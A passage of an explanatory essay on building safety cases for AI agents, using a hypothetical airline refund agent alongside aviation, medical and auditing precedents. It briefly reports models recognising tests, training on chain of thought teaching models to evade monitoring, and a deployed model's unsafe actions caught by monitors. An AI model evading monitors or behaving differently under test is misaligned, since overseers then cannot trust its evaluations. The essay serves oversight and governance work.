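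The claim that the agent rarely makes wrong payments depends on testing. Suppose the airline replays 3,000 varied past requests and finds 12 wrong payments, a rate of 0.4 per cent with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.65 per cent. At 2,000 requests a day, the upper bound corresponds to 13 wrong payments a day, which would cost at most €1,300.

The airline also has to claim that new requests will resemble the replayed ones, or that staff will see those that don't. Flehmig and colleagues propose a monitor with two parts. One detects inputs unlike those the system learned from, and the other shows a person what the system is doing so they can tell whether it is handling the new situation. The proposal is a design without test results, so the airline would have to test it, perhaps on requests from last winter's storms. A detector that is too sensitive would send staff many requests that the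 agent could have handled.

Wrongful refusals need a separate claim, because a spending limit doesn't protect a customer who is wrongly denied money. The airline could use ordinary code to check her fare class, booking time and insurance, give her the result as the reason for any refusal, and have an employee review every appeal. To support the claim, it could add refusals it knows are wrong to the appeals and count how many the employees correct.

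The last claim is that the airline would notice if the agent got worse and could then stop it. The evidence might be a log that the agent cannot alter, alerts for unusual numbers of payments, and a drill in which staff press the stop button.

Doubts about the separate claims add up. If the main claim depends on all five of these claims, and an evaluator is 95 per cent sure of each, the evaluator may be only 75 per cent sure of the main claim. Readers can see this accumulated doubt in a safety case, but not in a single impressive test score.

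### What OpenAI proposes

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

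The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the details. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of test recognition that would block further progress. They should store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, since training on it could teach the model to evade monitoring.

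The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's internal checks in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case for a training run and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause all affected training.

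A 2006 crash shows why the dissenting report matters. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they normalised a danger that the case should have exposed.

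OpenAI's plan could fail in the same way, because the company writes the case, judges it and decides when to proceed. The dissenter and the senior leaders all work for the company, which loses money if the run stops. Giving auditors access would help if they could publish their conclusions.

The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and before it moves from staff to customers. An airline could use the results in its own case, but it would need to know the assumptions behind them. If the developer's argument depends on customers reviewing irreversible actions, it no longer applies once the airline switches that review off.

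### The gap that interpretability would fill

The weakest step in the refund agent's case is the assumption that it will decide tomorrow's requests as it decided the 3,000 replayed ones. Nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements the way engineers trace flight software, so the airline has a list of correct decisions but can't explain what produced them. Internal audits and monitoring of the agent's reasoning can fill only part of this gap, because both can miss problems.

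The airline can instead build a case that depends less on the agent behaving with real customers as it did in tests. Its spending limits cap its losses at €75,000 a day even if the agent behaves quite differently. The limits do not help with refusals. Someone writing a dissenting report might ask whether the agent refuses more customers who write in poor English, and the testers could answer from the 3,000 requests only if they had looked for that pattern. The risk of missing such a bias is the best reason to let readable code decide refusals.

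If the airline removed the spending limits, its main claim would depend almost entirely on the untested assumption. The same is already true for an unattended agent that can change any of the airline's computer systems.

### Three deployments compared

The levels in this table are illustrative and don't come from any law or standard. A company with more at stake should set stricter levels. Each failure bound is a 95 per cent upper bound.

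| | Coding assistant, with every change reviewed | Refund agent with a €100 limit | Unattended agent with access to production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No minimum, but the team measures it | Same decision in all five runs for 95% of test requests | Same choice about irreversible actions in all 20 runs of every test task |
| Failure bound | Serious faults in 2% of changes after review | Wrong payments on 1% of requests | One harmful action in 100,000 |
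| Record | Version history with the reviewer's name | Tool calls, policy text and model version, in a log the agent cannot alter | The refund agent's record plus the raw chain of thought, which a monitor reads as the agent works |
| Explanation | The reviewer can say what the change does | A readable rule for every refusal; none for payments | A plan that a person approves beforehand, and proof that the monitor notices departures from it |
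| Means of reversal | Restore the previous version | Pay customers who were wrongly refused; accept wrong payments up to the daily limit | Rehearsed recovery from backups the agent cannot reach; code blocks anything that staff could not restore |

The coding assistant's low requirements depend on how many faults its reviewers catch. If 10 per cent of its changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 2 per cent of changes will still be faulty after review. If reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent, as in the planted-command experiment, 8.6 per cent of changes will still be faulty. To get back to 2 per cent, the team could improve its reviews or find an assistant that makes serious faults in no more than about 2.3 per cent of changes.

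The refund agent's failure bound is easy to test. The airline needs 300 runs without an error, or a larger set with few errors, such as the 3,000 requests with 12 errors. Consistency has its own row because an agent could meet the failure bound while its few mistakes affected customers at random.

The unattended agent would need 300,000 clean runs. At €1 each, these would cost the airline €300,000, and it would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. Even then, the agent might have recognised the runs as tests. In March 2026, Rabanser and colleagues wrote that no current agent came close to 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Models have improved since, but nobody has published evidence that one now meets such a bound on production systems.

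An airline that can't meet the requirements in the right-hand column can still let the agent do some of the work alone. It could let the agent read logs and restart a failed server without approval, because mistakes in these tasks are easy to fix, but require a person to approve any change to a database. Each permission then needs its own evidence. This is slower than giving the agent full access, but the airline would know which permissions are supported by evidence.

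### Setting the threshold before the results

A company that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one its agent has met. NASA did something similar when it redefined failure for the shuttle's turbine blades. The remedy is to write down the pass mark, and what happens if the agent misses it, before testing starts.

The best evidence that this works comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Later trials may have tested less promising treatments, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

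AI companies have some experience with setting thresholds in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says the company will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a "Critical" level requires safeguards during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it then applied its strictest controls to Astra and left a significant number of tasks paused. The threshold probably contributed to this response, though the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier would have been a reason to act even without it.

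The framework leaves room for its standard to weaken. It does not put a number on "sufficiently", and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its safety advisers. The company may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update such policies as they learn more. They should be able to, but a company that changes a threshold should publish both versions and say whether it already knew its model's results when it made the change.

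Outsiders also need to be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, covers a proposal OpenAI's leaders made around the start of December. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability level, and the first such test would focus on monitorability. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

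A company can also decide in advance what to do when nobody is sure. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to wait. The rule is too new to have a track record. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

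### Testing the reviewers

Planted test cases measure whether people still pay attention. Airports have used them for decades. Software adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it.

Planting also makes what reviewers are looking for less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

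An airline could plant one wrong refusal among every 50 that an employee reviews. Someone who reviews 200 a day would see about 80 planted cases in a month. If the employee caught 60, the airline would know they catch about 75 per cent, give or take ten percentage points. Without planted cases, and with one real mistake in 500, the employee would see about eight mistakes a month, and nobody would know how many they had missed.

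Planted cases do not guarantee that the whole system works. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had for years been tested with fake threats projected into X-ray images. Some of the failures involved items on people's bodies, which the projected images don't test. A company should therefore plant several kinds of mistake, and change them often so that reviewers don't learn to recognise the tests.

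In AI, Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can reveal inattention. No published trial seems to have tested whether planting them regularly keeps an agent's reviewers attentive.

### Reporting incidents

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing it on to other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets crews report such mistakes in confidence. The system is run by NASA rather than the regulator, and people who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

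Rabanser and colleagues credit the aviation reporting system with enormous gains in safety, though they give no figures, and want something similar for agents, with each report labelled by the kind of failure. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and nobody ran a comparison without the reporting system. Because reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a problem is. Their clearest value is in letting one company learn from another's near miss.

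Some evidence from AI suggests that incidents make good tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that, once staff began using it, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in use. It also replayed a small set of the earlier situations with a new monitor, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. But OpenAI judged its own results, and a monitor built after a failure is likely to do well on that failure.

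For an airline, protecting people who report problems may matter most. An employee who clicked "always allow" and nearly lost a day's bookings will keep quiet if reporting it could get them fired.

### Approvals that expire

An agent's approval should lapse when the agent changes, whether through a new model, a new tool or an edit to the policy. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of keeping an outdated approval. Boeing's original safety analysis said that new software could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but according to a 2019 investigation by The Seattle Times, the analysis it had given regulators still showed the old figure. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

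Some AI developers already review their approvals. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities. No published evidence shows how many problems such reviews catch.

To avoid full retesting after every small edit, the airline could run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 requests and have staff examine only the decisions that differ. If 60 differ, one employee can review them in five hours at five minutes each. Some differences will come from chance, so the airline should first run the old version twice to see how often its decisions change between runs. The airline would also need a contract requiring the developer to announce changes to the model.

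### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company can see raw reasoning, unreleased models and failed tests that the public never sees. In September 2026, according to a headline that accompanies 卜's article, OpenAI agreed to let outside organisations assess safety while it trains and develops models. METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack show how much such access can reveal. But METR arrived after the damage was done, and OpenAI limited what METR could quote and investigate. Nobody has yet shown that permanent evaluators stop an AI company from lowering its standards.

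Evidence from other industries suggests that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the trial, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

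Basing inspectors on site is not enough by itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at nuclear power plants, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid over several years. Inspectors can get used to warning signs just as plant staff can, which is a reason to rotate them.

An evaluator whom the developer invites, pays and can dismiss is in much the same position as the Gujarat factories' usual auditors. AI companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators to them, and agree in advance to let the evaluators publish their conclusions without company approval. The companies would still need to withhold trade secrets and dangerous details, but they should not be able to remove a finding merely because it is unwelcome.
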